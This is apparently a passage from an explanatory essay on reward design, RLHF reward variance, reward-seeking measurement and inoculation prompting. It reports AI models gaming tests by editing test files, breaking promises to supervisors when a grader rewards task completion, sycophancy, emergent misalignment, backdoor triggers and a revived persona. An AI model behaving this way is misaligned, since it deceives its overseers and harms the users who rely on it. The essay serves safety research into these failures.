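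This is good evidence that value reports can agree on the best answer and still differ enormously in how well they teach. It doesn't show which kind of partial credit is best in general, because all the networks had the same design and a different design might learn better from other scores. The training scores also came from simple formulas fitted to people's ratings, and the formulas left out some of the detail in what people did.

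Knowing about machine learning didn't clearly help. Networks trained on scores from people who said they knew it fairly well were not significantly better, and neither were those trained on scores from people who had played Set before. But only 12 of the 36 participants said they knew machine learning fairly well, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

### Telling people what the learner needs

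Instructions may help teachers more than general knowledge does. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) compared people who taught in their own way with people who got advice based on a computed teaching method. In the largest experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two options each. A face counted as angry if its eyebrows were raised at the outer ends and its mouth turned down, whatever the other features were.

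With 16 features, four examples are enough to teach this:

1. Show an angry face.
2. Change all 14 irrelevant features at once and show the result, which is still angry. This proves that none of those features matter.
3. Change only the eyebrows and show that the face is no longer angry.
4. Restore the eyebrows, change only the mouth, and show that this face isn't angry either.

Many people instead changed features one at a time. That makes sense with a human pupil, who might not notice 14 changes at once, but teaching this robot the same thing that way would take 17 examples.

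Of the 80 people who taught in their own way, 17 gave enough information to identify the right rule, and only one did so with the fewest possible examples. They had a reason to try, since the researchers had promised extra pay to whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. Among the 80 who got step-by-step instructions, 41 identified the rule and 17 did so with the fewest examples. After as many examples as the best method needs, the robot classified 82% of faces correctly with instructed teachers and 39% with the others. (It answered "not sure" unless every rule that was still possible gave the same answer, so 39% is not as bad as it sounds.)

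General advice helped less than exact steps. Cakmak and Thomaz told another 40 people to show angry faces that differed as much as possible, and other faces that were almost angry. This group's robots learned faster than those of people given no advice, but more slowly than those of people given exact steps. Some people in the group said they didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.

Similar advice helped people teach a program to recognise a hand-drawn letter alpha, and to tell polar bears from other animals. In the polar bear task, people had to choose pictures that the program might confuse with polar bears, and many picked a panda. Pandas look like polar bears to people, but the program compared only the colours in each picture and where they were, so a wolf in the snow was a more useful example. Even people who had heard how the program compared pictures relied partly on what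 looked similar to them.

All this advice was about which examples to choose, so a mistake in following it only wasted an example. Developers also have to write the advice only once for each kind of learner, because it works for any rule of the same type. But people can find it harder to follow than they realise. Of the 80 people who got exact steps for the faces, 57 reported no problems, but only 17 followed the steps perfectly. People usually showed the two angry faces correctly but lost track of which features they had already changed for the others. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a person show the two very different angry faces, and that the robot then change one feature at a time and ask whether the face is still angry.

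## Rewards designed for the learner that will be trained on them

Advice to teachers, like Cakmak and Thomaz's, changes the feedback people give a learner. Developers can also leave that feedback unchanged and adapt the rewards they compute from it. Two older results about hand-written rewards show what adapting rewards can achieve.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

A reward that comes only at the end of a long task gives a beginner little to learn from, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. The agent may then collect these instead of finishing the task, like the virtual dog that earned praise by walking laps. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes potential-based shaping, a kind of extra reward without this risk.

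The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the usual reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. As the number of steps grows, the discount shrinks the last state's potential toward 0. If the task has an end, the designer sets the potential there to 0. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent can't change where it started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change.

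Suppose a robot is five steps from its charger, and Φ is minus the number of steps left. With γ = 1, each step closer adds 1 to the reward and each step away subtracts 1. The robot gets rewarded for progress from the start, but it gains nothing by walking back and forth.

The extra reward is a false report of a single step's value, since a step towards the charger is worth nothing to the designer if the robot never arrives. But the rewards still rank whole policies as accurately as before. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other form of extra reward gives this guarantee to a designer who knows nothing about how the environment works.

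How much the extra rewards help depends on the potential and on the learner. The ideal Φ(s) is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from s onwards. With this potential, the best action earns 0 on average and every other action earns less, so an agent that looks only one step ahead acts perfectly. A designer who knows this Φ has already solved the task, but a rough version can still help. An agent that plans perfectly gains nothing from any Φ, because it would find the best policy without it.

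### A different reward for a limited agent

Preserving the best policy is less useful if the agent can't carry it out. Around 2010, Singh, Lewis and Sorg asked which reward a designer should give to an agent with such limits, and called this the optimal reward problem. It is a case of maximising V(L(D)) in which D is a reward function and V measures the result by the designer's own reward. No other reward function can beat the designer's own for an agent without limits, but a different one may work better for a limited agent.

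In one of their experiments, a simulated bird hunts for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer cares only about the number of worms eaten. A bird that plans only a few steps ahead often can't foresee a meal, and then a reward for eating gives it no reason to prefer one move to another. Such birds ate more worms when they also received a reward for going to places they hadn't visited recently.

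Rewarding the bird based on where it has been is substituting, because the designer doesn't care where it has been. The reward couldn't help a bird that was able to plan the whole hunt, and could distract it. The designer also usually has to try several rewards to find one that suits the agent. This takes little compute for a bird in a grid, but much more for a large language model, because each trial is a training run.

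### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues ask a similar question about the reward models in RLHF. They assume that there is a true reward r*, which the developers can't observe, and a reward model r, which they use in its place. Accuracy, the share of output pairs that r ranks the same way as r*, depends only on the order of the scores. Their other measure, reward variance, depends on the distances between them:

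reward variance = the average of (r(y) − r̄)².

The average is over the outputs y that the language model produces for a prompt, and r̄ is their mean score. Outputs that the language model never produces don't count, so the same reward model can have high variance for one language model and low variance for another.

Suppose a language model gives one of two answers, each half the time. If a reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.52, both scores are 0.01 from the mean, and the variance is 0.0001. If it scores them 0.1 and 0.9, the variance is 0.16. Both pairs of scores rank the answers in the same order, so the reward model is equally accurate in both cases.

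The difference matters because RLHF normally trains the language model with policy-gradient methods, which make an output more likely to the extent that its reward exceeds the average. In this example, the push towards the better answer is p(1 − p) times the difference in score, where p is the current probability of that answer. With p = ½, that is ¼ × 0.02 = 0.005 for the close scores and ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2 for the distant ones, 40 times as much.

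Razin and colleagues' first theorem turns this into a limit on the speed of training. The time it takes to raise the average reward by a given amount, whether the true one or the reward model's, is at least

C × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

The factor C depends on the size of the improvement, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the length of the outputs, and how sharply the network responds to changes in its weights. Low variance makes the push small at the start, and they show that it also prevents the quick growth that would make up for this.

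Raising the variance from 0.0001 to 0.16 multiplies it by 1,600. The cube root of 1,600 is about 12, so the minimum training time falls about twelvefold if C stays the same. The theorem gives only a minimum, and actual training can take much longer. For a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible output, the minimum scales with the variance to the power −1/2 instead, so it falls by a factor of 40.

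A developer may not be able to raise the variance by multiplying all the rewards by a large number, because outputs that the language model hardly ever writes may already have scores at the ends of the available range. Suppose the reward model that gives 0.50 and 0.52 to common answers also gives −1 to gibberish and 1 to a brilliant answer, each of which the language model writes once in a million attempts. The scores run from −1 to 1, but their variance is still about 0.0001. To raise the variance within that range, the developer has to widen the gap between the common answers' scores relative to the gap between the rare ones'.

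The second theorem uses the simplified language model to show that a reward model's accuracy does not determine how quickly a policy improves. For any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement. Another reward model, with an accuracy of at most 2/N for N possible outputs, produces that improvement in a time at most on the order of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the starting probability of some good output y*. With 1,000 possible outputs, this second reward model can rank 99.8% of pairs wrongly. The policy still improves quickly because the reward model scores y* far above every other output, so its errors in ranking the others hardly matter.

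The third theorem compares two reward models that each give 1 to a different good output and −1 to everything else. A language model that already writes the first output fairly often learns quickly from the first reward model. If it writes the second output with a probability of at most 1/T², learning from the second reward model takes time at least proportional to T. The result is reversed for a language model with the opposite probabilities, even if the two language models start out equally good by the true reward. Skinner had the same problem with his pigeons, since a trainer can't reward a movement that the bird never makes.

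Razin and colleagues point out that accurate reward models can still be good teachers. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a learner quickly and others slowly.

### Testing this on a language model

They tested the theory by training the language model Pythia-2.8B. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained five new reward models on the labelled pairs. The five differed in how many of their training prompts had answer pairs generated by Pythia rather than taken from an existing dataset.

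The researchers made a sixth reward model by taking the true reward and shrinking its scores by a factor of 1,000 on half of the prompts. This kept every ranking correct but lowered the variance. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale before measuring them.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
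| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with shrunken scores improved Pythia much more slowly than less accurate models did, which is not very surprising because it gave almost no guidance on half of the prompts. The unaltered true reward is a more convincing case, because in the first couple of the six epochs (rounds of training) it improved Pythia less, by the true standard, than an imperfect reward model did.

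The advantage didn't last, because with the imperfect reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could eventually fall. It could fall because of reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Language models trained with accurate reward models also typically reached a given level of true reward with less drift from the starting model. A less accurate reward model with more spread-out scores therefore works better mainly when training is short, as it often is in RLHF.

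Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the improvement in true reward after one epoch. The average of variance and accuracy had a higher correlation, 0.940, while accuracy alone had a negative one. But six reward models is a small sample, and one of them was designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance. In four versions of the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance was only between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure still had a correlation of at least 0.73 in three of these, but only 0.29 in the fourth, where the five trained reward models had similar variances, so there was little variation to compare.

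The table also suggests a way to tailor rewards without anyone giving a false report. The more of Pythia's own answers a reward model had trained on, the better it separated them. Developers can get this effect by asking people to compare answers from the language model they are about to train. The raters report what they think, and the developers tailor only by selecting the pairs. However, the resulting reward model is less accurate about other answers.

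Razin and colleagues' tests with public reward models show why variance isn't enough. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three language models in the main test, and its own scores rose the most during training. But it was the least accurate on the language models' answers. For the smallest Pythia model, it produced a true improvement of 0.108, compared with 0.176 for the best reward model.

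### Training methods that rescale by themselves

Most of these experiments used a method called RLOO, which compares rewards for the same prompt but keeps the size of the differences. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative, also evens out the sizes. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt and replaces each reward with

(reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

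The scores 0.50 and 0.52 then become −1 and 1, as do 0.1 and 0.9. Shrinking all the scores for a prompt makes almost no difference, so GRPO should largely correct for the flaw in the sixth reward model in the table.

How a teacher assigns partial credit still matters after normalisation, because the spacing between scores affects training. Suppose three outputs score 0, 0.1 and 1. After normalisation, they get about −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4. If the scores are 0, 0.9 and 1, they get about −1.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The order is the same, but training discourages the middle output in the first case and encourages it in the second.

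Normalising can also magnify mistakes. GRPO can scale up a reward difference of 0.02 to the same size as one of 0.8, even if the small difference is only an error in the reward model. Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all the rewards also magnifies the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, though doing so didn't change the overall pattern of results in their preliminary tests.

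They tried GRPO only in the comparison of public reward models. The best reward model still differed between language models, but for one of the three language models, all four reward models did about equally well, with true improvements between 0.274 and 0.290. That fits the idea that normalisation does part of the tailoring, though there are too few results to be sure.

None of this requires people to exaggerate. A rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't say how much better it is. The reward model and the training method set the gap between the two rewards afterwards, so developers can rescale rewards freely and keep the original comparisons as an honest record.

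### Does a reward say what is good?

Razin and colleagues treat the true reward as a statement of what people want and ask how to achieve that quickly. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects this view of rewards, arguing that trained agents won't mainly care about getting reward and that a reward doesn't represent how good an outcome is.

The argument starts from what a reward does inside a policy-gradient method. The number isn't a goal written into the network. It only sets the size and direction of an update:

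change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × (direction that makes the action more likely).

Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater". Suppose someone presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the press can't strengthen thoughts about it. Even if the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing and turn it into a robot that no longer tidies up.

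A critical commenter on the essay objects that training does select for reward, since developers use gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of it. Developers also choose between training methods partly by how much reward the resulting agents earn. Turner replies that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much reward as one that seeks reward.

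A single reward doesn't measure how good an outcome is. Adding 5 to every reward and to the baseline leaves the update unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Potential-based shaping can likewise greatly change the reward for a step without changing the best policy.

The argument is less convincing about a reward function as a whole. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms end up with the policy that earns the most reward, and for these the reward function does define what counts as best. Turner answers that the guarantee requires far more exploration than any real agent does. For example, a person's brain would reward taking cocaine, but that doesn't force everyone to try it.

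The more thoroughly a learner optimises a reward, the more it matters that the reward reflects value accurately. Early in the Pythia runs, the spacing of the scores had a large effect on progress, and an inaccurate reward model could train the language model better than an accurate one. Later, the language model had time to find the outputs that the reward model wrongly scored highest, and those errors began to matter.

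The essay also mentions two cases that its argument might not cover. The first is an agent trained on many different tasks, which might develop thoughts about reward because they are useful in every task, while each skill is useful only in some. The second is language models, which are trained on a great deal of text before reinforcement learning begins, and which Turner had not yet analysed.

Turner later conceded that this second gap matters. A language model already knows what rewards and graders are, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the beginning. Since 2022, Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely, but still defends both claims and says that critics confuse finding an unintended way to do well on a task with caring about the reward signal for its own sake. For example, a model that writes the expected test results into its code instead of solving the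 problem has found an unintended way to do well, but that doesn't show that it cares about the reward signal itself.

### Models that follow their grader

A model that follows its grader (the process that scores its outputs) acts the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. This makes it hard to tell from behaviour alone what a model is pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believe about their grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that these beliefs guide its behaviour.

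Simply telling the model about the grader in a prompt doesn't work well, because it may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore took two copies of each model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. The other copy's documents say the reverse. The measure is

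grader gap = (rate of double quotes in the first copy) − (rate of double quotes in the second copy).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the leadership has −100, and one that ignores both has 0. The documents need to mention both parties because, if they described only the grader, a model that tries to please its users might reasonably infer that users like double quotes too.

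To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The gaps mostly pointed to the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think the extra training was too weak to overcome this.

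They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run, without any safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they hadn't just become more obedient to whoever the documents described. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

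A further test had higher stakes than the one with quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but couldn't finish its task without that tool. The documents for one copy of the model said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

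| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was least honest when it believed that honesty went unrewarded, and most honest when it believed that honesty was rewarded. The pattern was similar in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and the models learned to pass by editing the test files. The average grader gap on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for the one based on Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit test files.

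These results count against the idea that models trained by reinforcement learning largely ignore reward, but they don't show that the models pursue reward above all else. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the promise test, the dishonest choice also completed the task. An example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, comes closer to the definition. A late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray note suggesting that a grader rewarded even ones, and answered 4. But this is a single example, which the researchers picked for illustration.

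The method also can't distinguish between a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some closely related motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward itself. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways, though that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew between stages.

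Still, the results fit Turner's account of how rewards work. If thinking about the grader helps a model score well on many kinds of task, each reward strengthens that habit along with the skill the developers meant to teach. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that such thoughts affect performance. When researchers there suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

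### Tailored rewards for a learner that models its grader

Giving a dog a treat for slightly raising its paws works partly because the dog doesn't wonder what the trainer really wants. But the late version of o3 reasoned about what its grader rewards. For such a learner, a reward is also a clue to the grader's standards, and the learner may act on that clue in situations the teacher never considered.

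This makes some ways of tailoring riskier than others. Rescaling rewards within a prompt still gives the best answer the highest score, so pursuing high scores still leads a model toward the answer its developers want. Substituting a different reward can give the highest score to some other answer. For example, a developer might temporarily reward long explanations because they help a model learn to reason, even though users prefer short ones. A model that tracks what its grader rewards could learn to favor length and keep writing long answers, especially if the developer forgets to remove the reward later.

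Nobody in these experiments substituted rewards on purpose, so the risk is an inference from related results. The closest evidence comes from Redwood Research's models, which became more responsive to the grader after training that rewarded something their developers didn't want. Developers might reduce the risk by using inoculation prompting or by limiting substituted rewards to early training. In the promise test, changing the early model's beliefs about the grader moved its behaviour by 16 percentage points, compared with 78 for the late model.

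## Changing training prompts to suit how language models generalise

Developers can also change the training instructions while keeping the rewards and example answers the same. The instructions matter because a language model may generalise far beyond its examples, and the context of an example affects how it generalises.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the wording of the questions resembled a programming task.

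A model that wrote insecure code but was otherwise decent would have fitted the examples just as well, so the misalignment must come from the learner's inductive bias. Harmless examples can also cause misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to profess unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned.

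Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models behaved well on the standard questions.

### Asking for the flaw

Tan and colleagues turned this observation into a general method, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. The two groups found out late that they were working on the same idea, and agreed to use the same name for it. The method has four steps:

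1. Take training examples whose answers show something useful along with a flaw, and leave the answers unchanged.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the flaw.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues' simplest example uses school maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. A developer who wants only the capitals adds "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removes it after training. To keep the Spanish instead, she adds an instruction to use capitals. The table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered other questions when told only to be helpful and concise.

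| Instruction added during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Speak Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

Every training answer was in Spanish and in capitals, so the model separated two habits that it had only seen together. The separation wasn't always as complete. Without the request to be concise, the share of answers in English capitals fell from 75% to 35%. With GPT-4.1, the instruction to speak Spanish also made the model learn to use capitals less strongly.

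### Code that games its tests, and other flaws

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on a more practical problem by training Qwen 2 7B on programming exercises in which every solution cheated. Each prompt included one test, and the solution returned the value that test expected. The added instruction asked for code that would pass this test and fail on other inputs. The researchers then gave the model new exercises without the instruction and checked its solutions against the visible test and two hidden ones.

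The model trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more exercises than one trained without it. With two of the four instructions Wichers and colleagues tried, it even solved more than it had before training, although it had never seen an honest solution. They think it still learned from the cheating examples to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions, such as not to use the language C#, worked much worse, so it wasn't enough for the training prompts to differ from the later ones.

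They found similar benefits in three other settings, where the flaws were judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and being rude in online debates. The exact wording could matter a lot. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

To counter emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts. This greatly reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, on cheating at tasks and on unpopular tastes. The models still wrote insecure code afterwards, even without the sentence. The sentence described the assistant as malicious in general, and the models mostly did not learn that general malice.

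The method can also work when the developer knows only roughly what is wrong. In another test, half of the training examples contained insecure code and a secret trigger, and the other half contained neither. An instruction to be malicious only when the prompt contained "an unusual token" largely stopped the trigger from working, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger.

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from finished answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported using inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model may discover how to cheat on its own. They told the model in its prompts that cheating was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

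### Why a request changes what the model learns

Tan and colleagues attribute the effect to surprise, since fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gives the example answer a low probability. If the choice is only between English and Spanish, and the model gives Spanish a probability of p, then a Spanish example raises the log-odds of Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose p is 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.95 with an instruction to speak Spanish. Then 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05 when the instruction is added, so the push towards Spanish is about a twentieth as strong. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't make capital letters likely, so the model still learns to use them.

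Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula. If training continues until the model matches the examples, then

change in a trait in ordinary use = k × (level of the trait in the examples − level that the instruction already produces).

The number k measures how far the effect of training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a flaw scores 10 out of 100 before training and 90 in the examples, and k is 1. Without inoculation, training raises the score by 80, to 90. If an instruction brings the score to 85 before training, only 5 points are left to learn, so the score without the instruction ends up at 15. If the instruction brings it only to 30, 60 points are left to learn, and the score ends up at 70.

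The formula applies to wanted traits too, which explains some of the method's failures. In one test, Wichers and colleagues wanted GPT-4.1 mini to learn playfulness from answers that were playful and brief. Asking for brevity worked well. In another test, they wanted it to learn empathy from answers that were empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness stopped it from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. Across 32 measurements in this setting, k was consistently close to 1.

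A developer can choose an instruction before training by trying candidates on the untrained model and keeping the one that best brings out the flaw. In four cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the flaw and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The measure was useless in a fifth case, Qwen 2 7B on the programming exercises, because that model didn't yet follow instructions and none of the candidates made it cheat.

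The strongest evidence for the surprise explanation comes from an instruction that works only on a model with particular earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. If the prompts in this second stage said "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to speak German as Bob too. If they said "You are Alice", it kept speaking Spanish as Bob, since the prompt already made German answers likely. For a model that had skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" didn't stop German from spreading to other prompts. A similar test with capital letters worked less well, so the effect isn't fully reliable.

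Inoculation is a case of reframing. The developer trains exactly the same behaviour and never labels bad code as good, but the instruction changes what the behaviour implies about the model. Similarly, a programmer who slips a security hole into someone's website is probably malicious, while one who writes the same code for a security class is just doing what the teacher asked.

Obedience may not be what makes inoculation work. If inoculation worked by keeping the model's behaviour in line with its instructions, then training it on honest solutions to prompts that ask for cheating should do harm, because this trains the model to disobey. Wichers and colleagues tried this and found no significant loss of performance, though in one of two settings the model became worse at following instructions generally. In the comments on the groups' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, one of the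 researchers concludes that the method mainly stops training from strengthening a "reward hacking persona", a cheating character that the model picked up in earlier training.

### Traits that depend on the training prompt

If the same instruction appears in every example, the model may also learn to behave like the examples only when that instruction is present, regardless of its meaning. In ordinary use, without the instruction, the flaw then seems to disappear, but the wanted trait can disappear too.

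Researchers who repeated seven of the inoculation experiments found signs of this in most of them. In one, the training answers were playful and in French, and a fixed request for playfulness suppressed the French as well. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the request, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly. But in most of the other experiments, rewording brought back much of the flaw along with the wanted trait. Even irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits. Each result came from a single training run, so the details are uncertain, but part of inoculation's success seems to come from changing the prompt at all, rather than from what the prompt requests.

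*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation on three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and instructions that requested the flaw worked better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present at test time, so inoculation can't work only by teaching the model to tie the flaw to the instruction.

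Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that bring back a suppressed flaw. Their dataset had 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, and about 3,000 harmless answers. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time.

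With the training instruction, however, the rate was close to 100%, which is worse than without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought back the persona as much as 90% of the time in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction, brought it back. A different instruction, to answer personal questions as a famous person of the 20th century might, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

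They also found that innocent prompts can bring out emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" sentence gave misaligned answers when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. They also trained GPT-4.1 on Betley and colleagues' examples in which the user gives a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code. With a prompt that resembled those requests, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

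A tester who doesn't know how the developer trained the model is unlikely to guess such prompts, but looking inside the model may help. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil" sentence. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that sentence. For a range of other prompts, the researchers compared the model's internal activity just before it answered with its average activity on the training examples. Prompts that produced more similar activity also tended to produce more misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation for similarity of wording and meaning was only 0.67, and for a model trained on answers in capitals, that similarity didn't help predict which prompts would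 bring back the trained behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a common remedy, mixing insecure code with harmless conversations, and found the same problem. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when it had to format its answers like code. A developer who rejects inoculation because it hides flaws would therefore have to reject this remedy too.

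Anthropic's setting may be more favourable than these. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it wrote itself with the instruction in place. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using either its own answers or another model's. With the training instruction present, 11.6% of its replies to other questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's. Instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any effect. But training on its own answers didn't help Qwen3-32B.

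Anthropic's models also reason in writing before they answer. When Dubiński and colleagues added such reasoning to the training examples for DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. Something other than the reasoning may have caused most of that drop, since the rate was only 6.3% when they deleted the reasoning and kept the answers. Their experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so it is still an open question whether Anthropic's models have hidden triggers of this kind.

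### Removing a flaw without teaching the right answer

Suppressing a flaw is enough if the model already has a better behaviour to use instead, but it may not be enough for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports tests on maths problems where the user proposes a wrong answer. The researchers tried 16 instructions, each in two positions in the prompt, with four training runs per combination. Placing the instruction after the user's message worked best, reducing agreement with the wrong answer by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3.

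Yet the models gave a genuine correction less than 0.6% of the time in every condition. They refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. A test that only counted agreement would have recorded a success. The surprise explanation makes this less puzzling, because asking for the flaw in the training prompt weakens the pressure to learn it but adds no examples of what to do instead. In the sycophancy data that Wichers and colleagues used, for instance, the user was always right, so the data contained no examples of a user being corrected.

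Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the developer also has to know about the flaw before training. This is a serious limitation, because many side effects of training are surprising. One possible remedy is to have a language model read the training data and write the instruction. In a small trial, this suppressed flaws that were visible in the data, but a flaw that appears only as a side effect is harder to find by reading the data.

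Even a developer who knows the flaw may not be able to write an instruction that brings it out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to elicit harmful advice, perhaps because the untrained model refused to give it. The paper proposes replacing the instruction with a small trained add-on to the network. Instructions that do work could make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to show the flaw when someone asked for it.

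### Inoculating only the flawed examples

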